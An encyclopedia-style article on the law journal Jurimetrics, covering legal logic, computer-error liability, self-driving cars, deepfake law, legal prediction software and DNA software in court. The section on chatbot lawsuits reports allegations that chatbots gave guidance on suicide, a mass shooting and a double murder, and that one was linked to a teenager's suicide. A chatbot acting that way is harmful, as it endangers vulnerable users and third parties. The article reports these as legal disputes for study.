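# Artificial intelligence, algorithms and liability in the journal Jurimetrics

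## The journal and its early work on logic and computers

*Jurimetrics*, subtitled *The Journal of Law, Science, and Technology*, is an American law journal that appears four times a year. Its two publishers are the Science & Technology Law Section of the American Bar Association (ABA), the national association of US lawyers, and the Center for Law, Science and Innovation at Arizona State University's law school. The journal has covered computers since 1959. Early articles dealt with the use of logic to draft statutes and contracts. Later ones discussed who is liable when a computer makes a mistake, and recent ones have dealt with algorithms in court and at work and with the governance of artificial intelligence (AI).

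AI is one of many subjects in the journal. According to the *Jurimetrics Journal* page of Arizona State's Sandra Day O'Connor College of Law, its scope runs from the life sciences and engineering to statistics, and includes how courts and lawyers use technology and how government regulates it. The college calls it the oldest journal of law and science in the country and puts its circulation at more than 8,000. That figure includes every member of the American Bar Association (ABA) section, since membership includes a subscription; anyone else pays $85 a year. The ABA's *Jurimetrics Journal Email*, a page for advertisers, gives a lower figure of a little over 6,600 members who get the journal by email. The difference may come from outside subscribers or from figures of different dates. Either way, a large share of the readers are lawyers who belong to the section.

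Authors can send in articles, letters and shorter communications at most times of the year. The college asks for quality papers "in any field of law and science". Second- and third-year law students work as editors under an editor-in-chief. A separate Board of Editors runs the Loevinger Prize, $1,000 for the article that makes the best contribution to the field. The journal's editors and the law school's faculty cannot win it.

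### Loevinger's word and Allen's newsletter

The prize is named after Lee Loevinger, who invented the word "jurimetrics" ten years before the journal began. He was then a lawyer in Minneapolis, and later sat on the Minnesota Supreme Court and headed the antitrust division of the US Department of Justice. In *Jurimetrics*, an essay for the *Minnesota Law Review*, Loevinger (1949) attacked jurisprudence, the philosophical study of what law is, as "mere speculation about law". He wanted to replace it with jurimetrics, "the scientific investigation of legal problems", and wrote that jurisprudence was to jurimetrics as astrology is to astronomy.

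Loevinger reasoned that every law is based on the assumption that it will change how people behave, and that whether it does is a question of fact that researchers can investigate. Philosophical definitions, by contrast, seemed to him to change nothing. He thought that if all the lawyers in the world met and agreed unanimously on what law and justice are, judges would cite the result and decide their cases exactly as before. He then imagined a dozen young lawyers meeting after a year's research in jurimetrics to discuss questions such as how reliable the existing methods of detecting lies are, and how cross-examination compares as a test of testimony. He counted at least fourteen methods of detecting lies, from blood pressure to eye movements. He found a good deal of praise for cross-examination but no comparable body of research on it.

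Loevinger expected two objections in particular. One was that the social sciences lacked the techniques for such work, and he replied that ignorance is a reason to study. The other was that science leaves out values. He answered that people can judge the law by a moral standard only if they keep law and morals apart, because treating the two as identical puts the law beyond criticism. He also listed complaints that each new science had met, ending with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, and the complaint "how can you make a machine that will think?" He clearly expected that complaint to fail as the others had. The essay is a manifesto, though, and Loevinger could cite few results apart from lie detection and some studies of crime.

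The journal grew out of logic rather than measurement. In September 1959 Layman Allen, a legal scholar at Yale, launched *Modern Uses of Logic in Law* (*MULL*). Sudoc, the French library catalogue, lists *MULL* as the quarterly newsletter of the ABA's Electronic Data Retrieval Committee, with Yale Law School as co-editor. Data retrieval here meant finding cases and statutes by computer. Loevinger's interests soon overlapped with the committee's, and *Jurimetrics* (Loevinger, 1961) was an address to the committee on science and prediction in law. According to the *Foreword* (1963) to an issue of *Law and Contemporary Problems*, most of the field by then consisted of electronic storage and retrieval, the behavioral analysis of decisions, and symbolic logic.

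The last issue of *MULL* came out in June 1966, and the journal then took its new name from Loevinger's word, "jurimetrics". The encyclopedia entry *Jurimetrics*, by Lehman and Phelps, connects the new name with a burst of research in the mid-1960s, when computers had begun to make fast retrieval possible. The explanation is plausible, since a title about logic no longer covered the field, but the entry also dates the word to the 1960s, more than ten years too late.

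### How Allen's method works

In his essay, Loevinger quoted with approval Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, who wrote that the life of the law has been experience and not logic. A newsletter on logic in law was still compatible with this view, because Allen wanted to help the people who write legal documents. He never proposed to decide cases by deduction, and he accepted that judges would always have gaps to fill.

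Allen had published the method in the *Yale Law Journal* two years before the newsletter. In *Symbolic Logic*, Allen (1957) argued that much litigation over statutes, contracts and wills comes from ambiguities that the drafter never noticed. He proposed breaking a provision into its smallest statements and rejoining them with six connectives, each with one fixed meaning: "and", "not", "if", "if and only if", an inclusive "or" (one or the other or both) and an exclusive "or" (one but not both). He called the result "systematically-pulverized form". It is written in numbered and indented lines with few symbols, so that a lawyer without mathematical training can read it.

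Take a rule of the form "if A and B or C, then D". English allows two ways of grouping the conditions:

- if (A and B) or C, then D
- if A and (B or C), then D

Allen pointed out that arithmetic has the same problem. The expression 4 + 3 × 2 equals 10 or 14, depending on where the brackets go.

A simplified version of section 65 of the Uniform Sales Act, one of Allen's examples, shows how the two readings differ. A means that the seller has not yet delivered the goods, B that the buyer has repudiated the contract (refused to go on with it), C that the buyer has shown himself unable to perform it, and D that the seller may cancel. Suppose that the seller has delivered the goods, and that the buyer has not repudiated the contract but has run out of money and cannot pay. A and B are then false, and C is true. Under "(A and B) or C", the buyer's inability to perform is enough by itself, and the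 seller may cancel. Under "A and (B or C)", the goods must be undelivered, so the seller gets no right to cancel from this rule. The three conditions can be true or false in eight combinations, and the readings give different results in the two where A is false and C is true.

In ordinary prose a drafter can write "A and B or C" without noticing the ambiguity. In Allen's form the drafter has to choose whether B and C share a line under A. For the real section 65, which adds a third kind of fault by the buyer, Allen grouped the buyer's faults and made non-delivery a condition for all of them. He was more interested in whether "if" in that section means "if and only if", which would rule out other ways to reach the same result. The section has three conditions (undelivered goods, some fault by the buyer, notice from the seller), and a court could ask of each whether it is indispensable, so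 the single sentence has eight possible readings. The same question affects the cut-down rule. Under "A and (B or C)", a seller who has delivered the goods can't use that rule to cancel, but another rule might still allow it.

Words such as "or" have decided real cases. In *Chichester Diocesan Fund v. Simpson* (1944), a man left the rest of his estate to whatever "charitable or benevolent" causes his executors might select. English law let executors choose among charities, but not among causes in general. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, read "or" as including causes that were benevolent but not charitable, so the gift failed. Under Allen's system, the drafter would have had to choose one of five symbols in place of "or". Two of them, for "and" and for "that is to say", would have made the gift valid. The fifth, a lower-case "or", was for drafters who wished to remain ambiguous,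 since a legislature may leave a point open on purpose.

"And" can be just as ambiguous. In *Normalized Legal Drafting and the Query Method*, Allen and Engholm (1978) discussed *State v. Hill*, a 1963 Louisiana case. The state banned anonymous telephone calls in which the caller used obscene language "and threats of any kind whatsoever". Hill had made an obscene call with no specific threat. The trial court required both elements and dismissed the charge, but the state's supreme court read "and" as "or", so obscene language alone was enough. Allen and Engholm observed that it did so without regard to the old maxim that courts should construe criminal statutes strictly.

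The two also described the limits of the technique. In the sentence "Persons who are doctors and lawyers qualify", logic can settle whether a person must be both, but not whether a psychologist with a doctorate counts as a doctor. The second uncertainty is vagueness, which drafters often want because it lets a rule cover cases nobody foresaw. A court can use the notation to lay the possible readings side by side, but not to find out which one a legislature had in mind forty years ago.

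The cost of unclear drafting is harder to establish. Allen asserted that it causes a large amount of litigation, but he did not give the count that Loevinger's program would have required. In *The Need for Clear Structure in 'Plain Language' Legal Drafting*, Allen and Engholm (1980) found a clause in a Senate health bill with three possible readings. Its requirement to offer comprehensive mental health services could apply to one, two or all four of the listed kinds of provider. They put the stakes at billions of dollars' worth of services, again without a calculation. The examples show that the ambiguity is real and sometimes decides who wins, but not how often.

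### Expert systems and machine learning

A rule in Allen's form is almost a computer program. An expert system is a program that reaches conclusions by applying rules collected from human experts. For the sales example, a programmer would enter "if A and (B or C), then D", the user would answer three yes-or-no questions, and the program would return the result. If the result is wrong, somebody can find the rule that produced it and correct it. People still use this method. Legalese offers a language called L4 for writing statutes and contracts as conditions that are true or false. In Jersey, in the Channel Islands, the government's drafters teach truth tables to their colleagues elsewhere, as the Jersey Legislative Drafting Office's *Guides to formal logic for legislative drafters* describe.

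Machine learning means building a program by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. For the same problem, a developer would collect past disputes between buyers and sellers, with the facts and outcome of each, and adjust the program until its outputs matched the outcomes as closely as possible. Nobody would have to decide how to group A, B and C. But the program might contain no line that a lawyer could point to as the rule about delivery, and it could be no better than its examples. If few sellers who had delivered their goods went to court, the program would have few examples to draw on in such a case.

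Expert systems follow naturally from Allen's work. Machine learning is closer to Loevinger's, and to the behavioral study of decisions that was under way by 1963, because it starts from what courts have done rather than from the wording of the rule. This difference also matters for liability, because a fault in an expert system usually comes from a rule that somebody wrote, whereas a fault in a learned program may come from thousands of examples rather than from any particular line of code.

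### The journal's interests before generative AI

Generative AI, which writes text and makes images on request, came into wide use from late 2022. Two modest indicators give some idea of what the journal favored in the years just before.

A 2018 symposium issue of Jurimetrics was drawn from the Governance of Emerging Technologies & Science Conference. The Center for Law, Science & Innovation highlighted three papers in it by past speakers, none of which is about AI. Karinne Ludlow compared how the United States, Britain and Australia had responded to mitochondrial donation, a reproductive technique that produces an embryo with DNA from three people. Jordan Paradise assessed precisionFDA, an online platform on which the US Food and Drug Administration seeks outside help to make genetic tests more accurate. Carla Reyes wrote about regulating distributed ledgers, the shared records behind blockchain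 and cryptocurrencies.

The other is the Loevinger Prize. The Center for Law, Science & Innovation announced Raffi Teperdjian as the volume 60 winner for *The Puzzle of Squaring Blockchain with the General Data Protection Regulation* (2020), on the European Union's main privacy law. Elizabeth Brown won for volume 61 with an article on workplace monitoring. The volume 62 prize went to Deven Desai and Christos Makridis for *Identifying Critical Infrastructure in a World with Supply Chain and Cross-Sectoral Cybersecurity Risk* (2022), according to the center's notice, *Loevinger Prize for Volume 62*. In *We Should Have Known SolarWinds Would Be a Target*, which appears to summarize the same research, Desai and Makridis combined a security company's data with federal figures on how much each sector of the economy contributes to the others. They found that a sector's own cybersecurity risk is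 a poor guide to the risk it faces through its suppliers. They concluded that the official list of sixteen critical sectors is incomplete because it omits professional services, which every other sector uses.

AI seems to have been one of several new technologies in the journal in these years, with blockchain and biomedicine at least as prominent. However, three papers and three prizes are a small sample, and the prize rules exclude the law school's own faculty. The journal also devoted a symposium to soft law for AI in 2020.

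Limited access to the journal makes a firmer judgment difficult. Loevinger's 1949 essay and Allen's articles on drafting are free to read in full in university repositories, but other journals published them. Readers of *MULL* need a JSTOR subscription or must pay, according to The Online Books Page's *MULL* entry. The later volumes in vLex's *Jurimetrics* (2025) listing, which extends to January 2026, are for subscribers. The center's announcements give a sentence or two on each of the 2018 papers, but only a title and citation for the articles by Teperdjian and by Desai and Makridis. There appears to be no complete public index of what the journal has published on AI.

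## Who pays when a computer or an AI system causes harm

In 1986 *Jurimetrics* published "Computer Error and User Liability Risk" by Raymond Nimmer and Patricia Krauthaus. A user here is the bank, hotel or public agency that runs a computer system and acts on its output, not the company that made it. Nimmer (1988) covered the same risk in a supplement to the legal treatise *The Law of Computer Technology*. Its part on users has separate headings for negligent use of a computer, negligent failure to use one, wrongful bill collection, and computer-generated messages that might cause a business to lose its legal rights. The treatise can't show how Nimmer and Krauthaus argued in the 1986 article, but it does show which court decisions Nimmer thought important.

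### Negligence and strict product liability

Suppose a pharmacy uses a program to calculate doses from a patient's weight. The program returns ten times the right dose, the pharmacist dispenses it, and the customer ends up in the hospital. Errors this large do happen. In one tax case Nimmer cites, a misplaced comma led the Internal Revenue Service to send a refund of more than ten times the amount due.

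The customer could sue the pharmacy for negligence, which is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. She would have to prove that the pharmacy owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable pharmacy would have, that this failure made her ill, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. The duty and the harm are easy to show. The carelessness is also easy to show if the pharmacist typed an extra zero into her weight. If the pharmacist typed the right weight and the program misplaced a decimal point, the claim depends on whether a reasonable pharmacist would have noticed that the dose was too high.

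Proof was already a problem in 1977, when Chandler pointed out in *Computer Transactions* that courts had no clear standard of reasonable care for using a computer. A customer would also struggle to prove that a person's negligence, and not an unavoidable machine error, had caused the injury. Chandler's solution was *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself. It would help only if courts accepted that computers are usually reliable, because the more reliable the machine, the more likely it is that a person made the mistake.

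The customer could claim negligence against the maker too, or she could use strict product liability, which makes a maker or seller liable for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. For a strict liability claim, she would need to show that the program is a product, that it was defective when it left the maker, and that the defect injured her.

FindLaw's *Avoiding Tort Claims for Defective Hardware & Software* distinguishes two kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from what its maker intended, and a design defect if it matches its specification but a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The misplaced decimal point looks like a manufacturing defect, but the guide found no computer case that a plaintiff had won on that basis. The customer might do better to argue that the design was defective because the program had no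 warning for impossibly high doses.

### When relying on a computer is careless

An output can be wrong because of wrong data, old data or a bad rule, and the source of the error affects who should have caught it. Nimmer discusses a customs case about Holt Hauling, which ran a bonded warehouse, a store for imported goods still under customs control. Goods left the warehouse without the proper checks nine times. Twice, the customs brokers' delivery orders omitted the note that the goods were in bond. The other seven times, Holt's own computer operator failed to enter it. Holt lost its bonded status for a year, partly because its computer monitoring was inadequate.

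In *People v. Joseph* (1984), Illinois police made an arrest on a warrant that was 11 days out of date. Only the police could update their computer, so the court refused to let the delay justify the arrest and excluded the seized drugs from evidence.

In *Tripp v. Coler* (1986), the computer program worked as its designers intended. Illinois used averages and standard deviations to identify people who made unusually heavy use of Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, and cut off those whose use exceeded a maximum. The court held that the procedure violated Medicaid's statutory standards. It also held that the state violated due process by giving recipients too little time and information to appeal. It thought the state could fix the notice cheaply by photocopying the computer printout and enclosing it.

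Whether a user is careless to rely on a computer depends largely on what the user knew about it. In *Chernick v. Fasig-Tipton Kentucky* (1986), an auction company took information about a horse from the Jockey Club's computer system, which had a reputation for late data entry. The court found the company negligent because it knew its sale catalog was incomplete and should have told buyers. The company still didn't have to pay, because the buyer already knew about the horse's infertility.

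In *Johnson v. Johnson* (1986), by contrast, the court found that an investment manager was not negligent in using a computer system to pick stocks for charitable foundations. The stocks did badly in 1983 and 1984, and an expert testified that other methods were better. The court reasoned that the system followed a recognized theory of investment and the manager had no sign that it was faulty. Nimmer concluded that users may be culpable if they keep relying on a system once it is clearly not working properly.

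Under *Johnson*, the pharmacy has a fair defense if the wrong dose looked plausible and the program had never failed before. After one complaint about a wrong dose, its position would be closer to the auction company's. A trained pharmacist may also recognize a tenfold overdose on sight, whereas no investment manager could recognize a bad stock that way.

Failing to use a computer can also be careless. According to Nimmer, the first decision explicitly about this was *United States Fire Insurance Co. v. United States* (1986). A ship had struck the wreckage of a navigation beacon. The Coast Guard had searched for the wreckage with a three-armed protractor, although its manuals described a computer method as better, and its warning buoys were in the wrong place. The appeals court held the government liable. Freeman writes in *Understanding Computer Negligence Liability* that a defendant may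 breach its duty by not using accepted modern technology, but also that courts increasingly treat overreliance on computer output as a source of liability.

Some users pay even if nobody proves they were careless. After a computer error mixed hotel guests' luggage with that of the previous occupants, a court held the Grand Hyatt in New York liable for conversion, which means wrongly treating another person's property as one's own.

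### Claims against the maker

In the 1980s the maker was often harder to hold liable. Courts generally refused to let a buyer sue in negligence or product liability for purely financial loss. In a Florida case against the computer maker Viasyn, the buyer had lost profits and had paid to run its business without the system. The court held that the buyer needed to show personal injury or damage to property. The pharmacy's customer meets that test, but the pharmacy, which has lost only money and reputation, may not. The pharmacy may also have signed a contract that disclaims the maker's liability. Nimmer noted that such clauses are more effective against the maker's direct customer than against injured outsiders. The pharmacy could therefore have to compensate its customer and recover nothing from the maker.

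Causation is another obstacle. In *Akins v. District of Columbia* (1987), the plaintiff alleged that IBM had failed to maintain a pretrial release agency's computer. The computer broke down, the agency checked its records by hand, and a defendant went free and later committed an armed robbery. The court rejected the claim against IBM because the agency's inaction and a judge's decision came between the breakdown and the robbery, which IBM had no good reason to expect. The maker of the dosing program would also argue that the pharmacist's decision came between its program and the harm. That argument is weaker than IBM's because the maker sold the program so that pharmacists would follow the doses it gave.

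### Self-driving cars

A self-driving car takes over decisions from its user, which probably shifts much of the liability away from the user. *Jurimetrics* does not seem to have published a major article on who pays after a crash; Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez's article in the spring 2024 issue is about how to govern the vehicles' communications. Gary Marchant, the AI author most closely tied to the journal, published his main study of the question in a Boston University law journal with Rida Bazzi, who taught computing at Arizona State at the time. Marchant was then faculty director of the Arizona State center that co-publishes *Jurimetrics*.

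In *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, Marchant and Bazzi (2020) used the standard six-level scale of driving automation. At levels 0 to 2, the human does all or most of the driving. At level 3, the car drives itself but a human must be ready to take over, so a court may have to decide whether to attribute a crash to the car or its operator. At levels 4 and 5, the car needs no human backup, and the dispute after a crash is about the car.

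They expected carmakers to face lawsuits even over crashes their cars had not caused. In 2017 a motorcyclist ran into a self-driving General Motors car in San Francisco. The police report blamed only the motorcyclist, but he sued and GM settled. The following year an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across an unlit road in Arizona. A human driver would probably have hit her too. The car's laser sensor had reportedly detected her six seconds earlier, but Uber had disabled the automatic braking, and the human operator was watching television on her phone.

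A car that can see in the dark is safer than a human driver, but that ability also lets lawyers argue after almost any crash that the car should have seen the danger and stopped. Marchant and Bazzi concluded that the makers' share of liability, and perhaps the total value, could rise while accidents fell. They also predicted that jurors would distrust exotic technology and award punitive damages more often. They based this prediction on older vehicle cases and research into how jurors think, but later evidence about judges is consistent with it. In Rachlinski's *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, 967 trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to a human-driven one in identical circumstances.

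### Deepfake pornography and the right of publicity

A deepfake is a picture or video in which AI has replaced one person with another. The person who makes a pornographic one usually intends the result, so the main difficulty is finding a defendant and a legal claim, not proving carelessness. Isabella Constantino wrote about pornographic deepfakes in a comment (a shorter article, usually by a law student) in the spring 2024 issue of *Jurimetrics*. According to the abstract in Criminal Law Library Blog's *Articles and Comments from Jurimetrics Journal, Spring 2024 Issue*, AI has made it easier for ordinary people to alter or generate realistic pictures and videos, and most deepfakes on the internet are pornographic and made without the consent of the person shown. Judging by its title, the comment proposes a federal right of publicity to help regulate them.

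The right of publicity is a person's right to control the use of their name, image or likeness. In the United States it rests mainly on state law, and federal law does not protect it comprehensively, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence Prompts Renewed Consideration of a Federal Right of Publicity* (2024). The usual definition covers only commercial uses. It protects a celebrity whose face appears in an advertisement without permission, but a student whose classmate posts a fake nude of them without profiting from it may have no claim. A federal statute would help that student only if it also covered noncommercial uses.

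In a student note with a similar proposal, Denlinger pointed out that many state deepfake laws leave out pornography or protect its victims poorly, and that federal law prevents victims from suing the websites that host it. A federal right of publicity would let victims sue the sites and have the deepfakes removed, which matters because the creator is often anonymous or has no money.

The proposal depends on the exception for intellectual property law in Section 230, the 1996 law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The federal appeals court for the West Coast has read the exception as covering only federal intellectual property, while the one in Philadelphia has also applied it to a state right of publicity. A victim's chances against a platform can therefore depend on where she sues. If Congress created a federal right and classed it as intellectual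 property, the exception would apply under either reading.

Opponents of a right over one's likeness can object on free speech grounds that a broad right could also restrict satire, news and biography. Ramsey (2024), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed kinds of speech in which the government may ban the use of a person's likeness without consent: obscenity, child pornography, fraud and misleading commercial speech. A statute limited to these would be fairly safe from a free speech challenge. It might not cover a clearly labeled deepfake of an adult that is not legally obscene, and a broader law would be hardest to defend in that case. Ramsey also thought that existing state publicity laws and the federal law on false endorsement can often provide a remedy, so the gap in current law may be smaller than supporters of a new right suggest.

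The other objection is that platforms can't check everything their users upload, and would remove lawful material to avoid lawsuits. The NO FAKES Act, a bill to create federal rights in a person's voice and likeness, would respond by protecting platforms under certain conditions. JD Supra's *Comparing California's AI-Likeness Bills with the Federal NO FAKES Act of 2024* describes safe harbors for sites that host users' uploads, for links, and for tools that can make digital replicas. The bill would also leave state laws on deepfake pornography in force. The safe harbors answer much of the objection, but they would also undo some of what Denlinger wanted, because a victim might again be able to sue only the creator.

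Congress has so far chosen a different remedy, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Above the Law's *Act Protecting Adults From Deepfaked Porn To Be Signed Into Federal Law* (2025) welcomed it as a deterrent to school bullies and people who post revenge porn. The act creates no new right for victims to sue for damages, but the NO FAKES Act would. *Deepfakes in Domestic and International Perspective* (Ginsburg and Austin, 2025) quotes the 2025 version's aim of protecting "intellectual property rights in the voice and visual likeness of individuals", wording that fits the exception in Section 230. In spring 2026 Moyer still described the bill as a proposed solution.

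### The chatbot lawsuits

Lawsuits against chatbot developers also center on speech and causation. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan lists 2025 suits against OpenAI and Character Technologies and notes that state and federal courts have begun to decide the first major group of such cases. In *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, Rinkerman describes disputes and a criminal investigation in Florida over chatbots that allegedly gave guidance on suicide, a mass shooting at a university and a double murder. Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the first such lawsuit by a state.

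Courts still disagree about whether software is a product. In 1986 an Indiana court held that a contract for custom software was not a sale of goods, and judged the programmers by the standard of a skilled trade. Chatbot developers can argue that they provide information or expression, which product liability does not cover. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also declined to hold at that stage that its output was protected speech. Other courts need not follow this early ruling by a trial judge.

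The reasoning in *Akins* could help a developer whose chatbot advised a killer, because the killer's own decision comes between the advice and the deaths. But the court excused IBM partly because IBM had no reason to expect an assault, whereas a chatbot company may have the whole conversation on its servers. Rinkerman therefore lists, as one of the core issues, whether providers have a duty to identify likely misuse and users with bad intentions.

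Chandler's problem of proof is no easier with a learned program, which may contain no faulty line of code to show a jury. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for developers' liability but wants courts to add a malfunction doctrine. Under this doctrine, if a model's behavior is much like a person's crime or intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of legitimate safety expectations, a plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This is close to the inference Chandler wanted for ordinary computers. Ramakrishnan would also allow some claims for economic or emotional injury, which would relax the rule that defeated Viasyn's customer.

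The chatbot suits do little to settle the question of user liability in Nimmer and Krauthaus's title, because the defendant is the developer and the user is often the person who died. A pharmacy that relied on a chatbot for a dose would still face the older test of whether it had reason to distrust the answer. Developers may know far more about such reasons than their customers do, but Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a motive not to investigate or disclose new risks. Ramakrishnan's article therefore calls for regulation before release, with government or independent experts checking that developers look for those risks.

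## Algorithms that predict cases, produce evidence and monitor workers

The pharmacy customer's lawyer would want to know the chances of winning before suing. *Computer Models for Legal Prediction* (Ashley and Bruninghaus 2006), in volume 46 of *Jurimetrics*, compared programs that predict how a court will decide a case. According to the abstract, it considered their accuracy and whether they could explain their predictions and connect them with legal arguments. Kevin Ashley is a law professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and Stefanie Bruninghaus was his student there. Their program, Issue-Based Prediction (IBP), tests hypotheses about how a court will decide each issue in a new case.

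### How IBP predicts a trade secret case

IBP covers US trade secret law, under which a company can sue someone for taking its confidential business information. Bench-Capon, in the survey *HYPO's Legacy* (2017), describes the program's model of the law, which comes from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. The plaintiff wins if

V and S and (M or (C and U))

V means that the information was valuable, S that the plaintiff tried to keep it secret, M that the defendant used improper means to get it, C that the two sides had a confidential relationship, and U that the defendant used the information. The rule has the same structure as one in Allen's form.

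A person then reads the case and marks which of 26 factors are present. A factor is a typical pattern of facts that always favors the same side. For example, security measures favor the plaintiff, and telling outsiders the secret favors the defendant. Each factor in use belongs to one or two of the five issues.

Suppose a company keeps the formula for an adhesive in a safe and has its engineers sign a nondisclosure agreement, but has also shown the formula to some suppliers. An engineer leaves and starts selling an identical adhesive. Following the steps in *Issue-Based Prediction Basics*, a guide to an open-source version, the program would work roughly like this:

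1. No factor in the case concerns the value of the formula, so the program gives V to the plaintiff by default.
2. The nondisclosure agreement supports C and the identical product supports U. Nothing points the other way on either issue, so the plaintiff gets both.
3. On S the factors conflict. The safe and the agreement favor the company, and the disclosure to suppliers favors the engineer. The program searches for past cases with the same factors.
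4. Say it finds five, and the plaintiff won four. The program tests the hypothesis that the plaintiff should win on secrecy, and the fifth case is a counterexample.
5. If the plaintiff in the fifth case had also revealed its secret in a public forum, the program can explain the loss away. Public disclosure is a "knock-out" factor, one that raises a side's chance of winning by at least 80% over its usual rate, and the adhesive company did nothing of the kind.
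6. V, S, C and U now all favor the plaintiff. The program predicts that the company will win, and it doesn't need M.

If the algorithm could not explain away the fifth case, it would not resolve the secrecy issue in the plaintiff's favor. If it found no past case with all the same factors, it would drop one factor at a time and search again. The user also sees the counterexample, which is useful because the engineer's lawyer will probably cite it.

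IBP is partly an expert system, because people wrote its model and chose its factors, but it uses past decisions to settle conflicts that the model leaves open. A lawyer who disagrees with a prediction can find the issue or precedent that led to it.

### What the accuracy score measures

Ashley and Bruninghaus tested IBP on 186 published cases, which were not a random sample, by predicting each case from the others. In Bench-Capon's table of results, IBP got 170 cases right and 15 wrong and gave no answer in one, an accuracy of 91.4%. The baseline was Naive Bayes, a simple machine learning method that treats each factor as a separate piece of evidence. It got 161 right, or 86.5%, nine fewer than IBP.

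The ranking also depends on how one counts the cases a program leaves unanswered. HYPO, an older program that Ashley helped build for legal argument rather than prediction, gave no answer in 50 of the 186 cases. It was right in 68% of all the cases but 93% of those it answered, a slightly higher rate than IBP's.

A more serious limit is that people read the cases and identified the factors for IBP. Ashley and Bruninghaus built a second program, SMILE, to find the factors in written summaries of cases, and when IBP used SMILE's factors, its accuracy was closer to 70%. In 2022 Ashley still described finding factors automatically as a goal for researchers, according to the University of Pittsburgh School of Law (2022). The factors also leave out some detail from the facts. HYPO recorded how many outsiders had learned a secret, but once an analyst using IBP's system decides that a disclosure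 counts, a disclosure to one supplier is treated the same as a disclosure to fifty.

A prediction program can also score higher if its input was written after the outcome was known. Bench-Capon mentions a program that made the British news in 2016 by predicting decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with 79% accuracy. It used the text of published judgments, which the court wrote after deciding the cases. A lawyer who wants a prediction before trial has only the client's story and some documents, and the other side may dispute both.

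A correct prediction also does not show that the program reasoned as the court did. IBP might predict a win for the adhesive company because of the nondisclosure agreement, while the judge relied on evidence that the engineer had stolen a notebook. The prediction would still count as a success in the test. This seems to be part of why Ashley and Bruninghaus cared about explanations, since a lawyer can check an argument against the precedents but can do little with a bare result.

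In their abstract, they warn against relying on predictions to estimate a case's settlement value. A negotiator needs the probability of winning the particular case, which an average over many cases doesn't provide. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026), a study of a newer model that chooses among three outcomes, reports that accuracy falls to about one half for close cases in the middle of the probability range, where a prediction would be most useful to a lawyer.

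### DNA software in court

A program's output can also become evidence. *Jurimetrics* does not seem to have published an article on software that interprets DNA mixtures, criminal risk scores or AI-generated evidence, although this is uncertain without a full index. But courts have examined DNA software in some detail, and New York's highest court has ruled both against it and for it.

Police often find DNA from several people on one object, and the combined profile may fit many different sets of people. The Federal Judicial Center's *Probabilistic Genotyping Systems for Low-Quality and Mixture Forensic Samples*, a guide from the federal courts' research agency, describes how programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix deal with this. They simulate possible combinations of contributors, see how well each would account for the sample, and report a likelihood ratio:

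likelihood ratio = (probability of the DNA profile if the suspect contributed) ÷ (probability of the DNA profile if the suspect did not)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the profile is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if he did not. Both judges and jurors mistake this for odds of 1,000 to 1 that he contributed.

The court did so in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). John Wakefield had strangled a man in Schenectady County. Using an older method, the police laboratory calculated that only 1 in 1,088 unrelated people could have contributed to the DNA on the back of the victim's collar. The court called this the probability that an unrelated person had left the DNA. *The New York Court of Appeals Returns to Probabilistic Genotyping Software* (2022), a post on a forensic science blog, shows why that is wrong. The county had about 150,000 people, so about 138 of them would fit.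 If everyone in the county was equally likely to be the source before the test, the chance that the DNA came from someone other than Wakefield was 137 in 138.

TrueAllele produced far stronger figures, including a ratio of 5.88 billion for the cord. From the same starting point of 1 in 150,000, that gives odds of about 39,000 to 1 that Wakefield's DNA was on it. A ratio of 1,592 would give a probability of only about 1%. It therefore matters whether the size of the ratio is accurate, not just whether it is above 1.

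### Tests for admitting a program's output

New York judges ask whether the relevant scientists generally accept a method. In *People v. Williams* (2020), a narrow majority held that a trial court should not have admitted a different DNA program's results without a full hearing on this point. Only the laboratory that developed the program had tested it, some of the official reviewers worked for the same agency, and the developer had kept the program's workings secret. The majority wanted support from people "with no professional interest in its acceptance". Two years later, in *Wakefield*, the court upheld the use of TrueAllele because several validation studies had found it reliable, though one judge complained of a "jarring turnabout".

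The court did not say how accurate the program had been. The New York post reviews six published studies from the trial court's hearing, and the program's maker, Cybergenetics, took part in all six. In the most informative one, researchers mixed DNA from five known people in random proportions. They counted an error when the ratio was below 1 for a true contributor or above 1 for a randomly generated profile.

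| People in the mixture | True contributors missed, 1 nanogram of DNA | True contributors missed, 0.2 nanograms | Random profiles wrongly included, 1 nanogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 600,000 |
| 3 | 1 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 25 of 900,000 |
| 4 | 9 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 186 of 1,200,000 |
| 5 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 | 1,301 of 1,500,000 |

TrueAllele rarely implicated the wrong person. Even with five people in the mixture, it wrongly included about 1 random profile in 1,150, and the highest ratio it gave to a random profile was 1,592. It missed true contributors much more often, especially in small samples. The studies are good evidence that TrueAllele can tell contributors from unrelated people, but weak evidence that a ratio in the billions is accurate, because no laboratory can run enough comparisons to check it directly.

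An analyst also has to enter how many people contributed to the sample, which is often the hardest thing to know, and the software returns a figure no matter how poor the sample is. Relatives of the suspect can make the results misleading, since these programs generally assume that the contributors are unrelated. Two programs can also give contradictory results for the same sample. Outsiders who audited the code of a program that New York City's laboratory had developed found problems that mattered in individual cases, and the city no longer uses the program.

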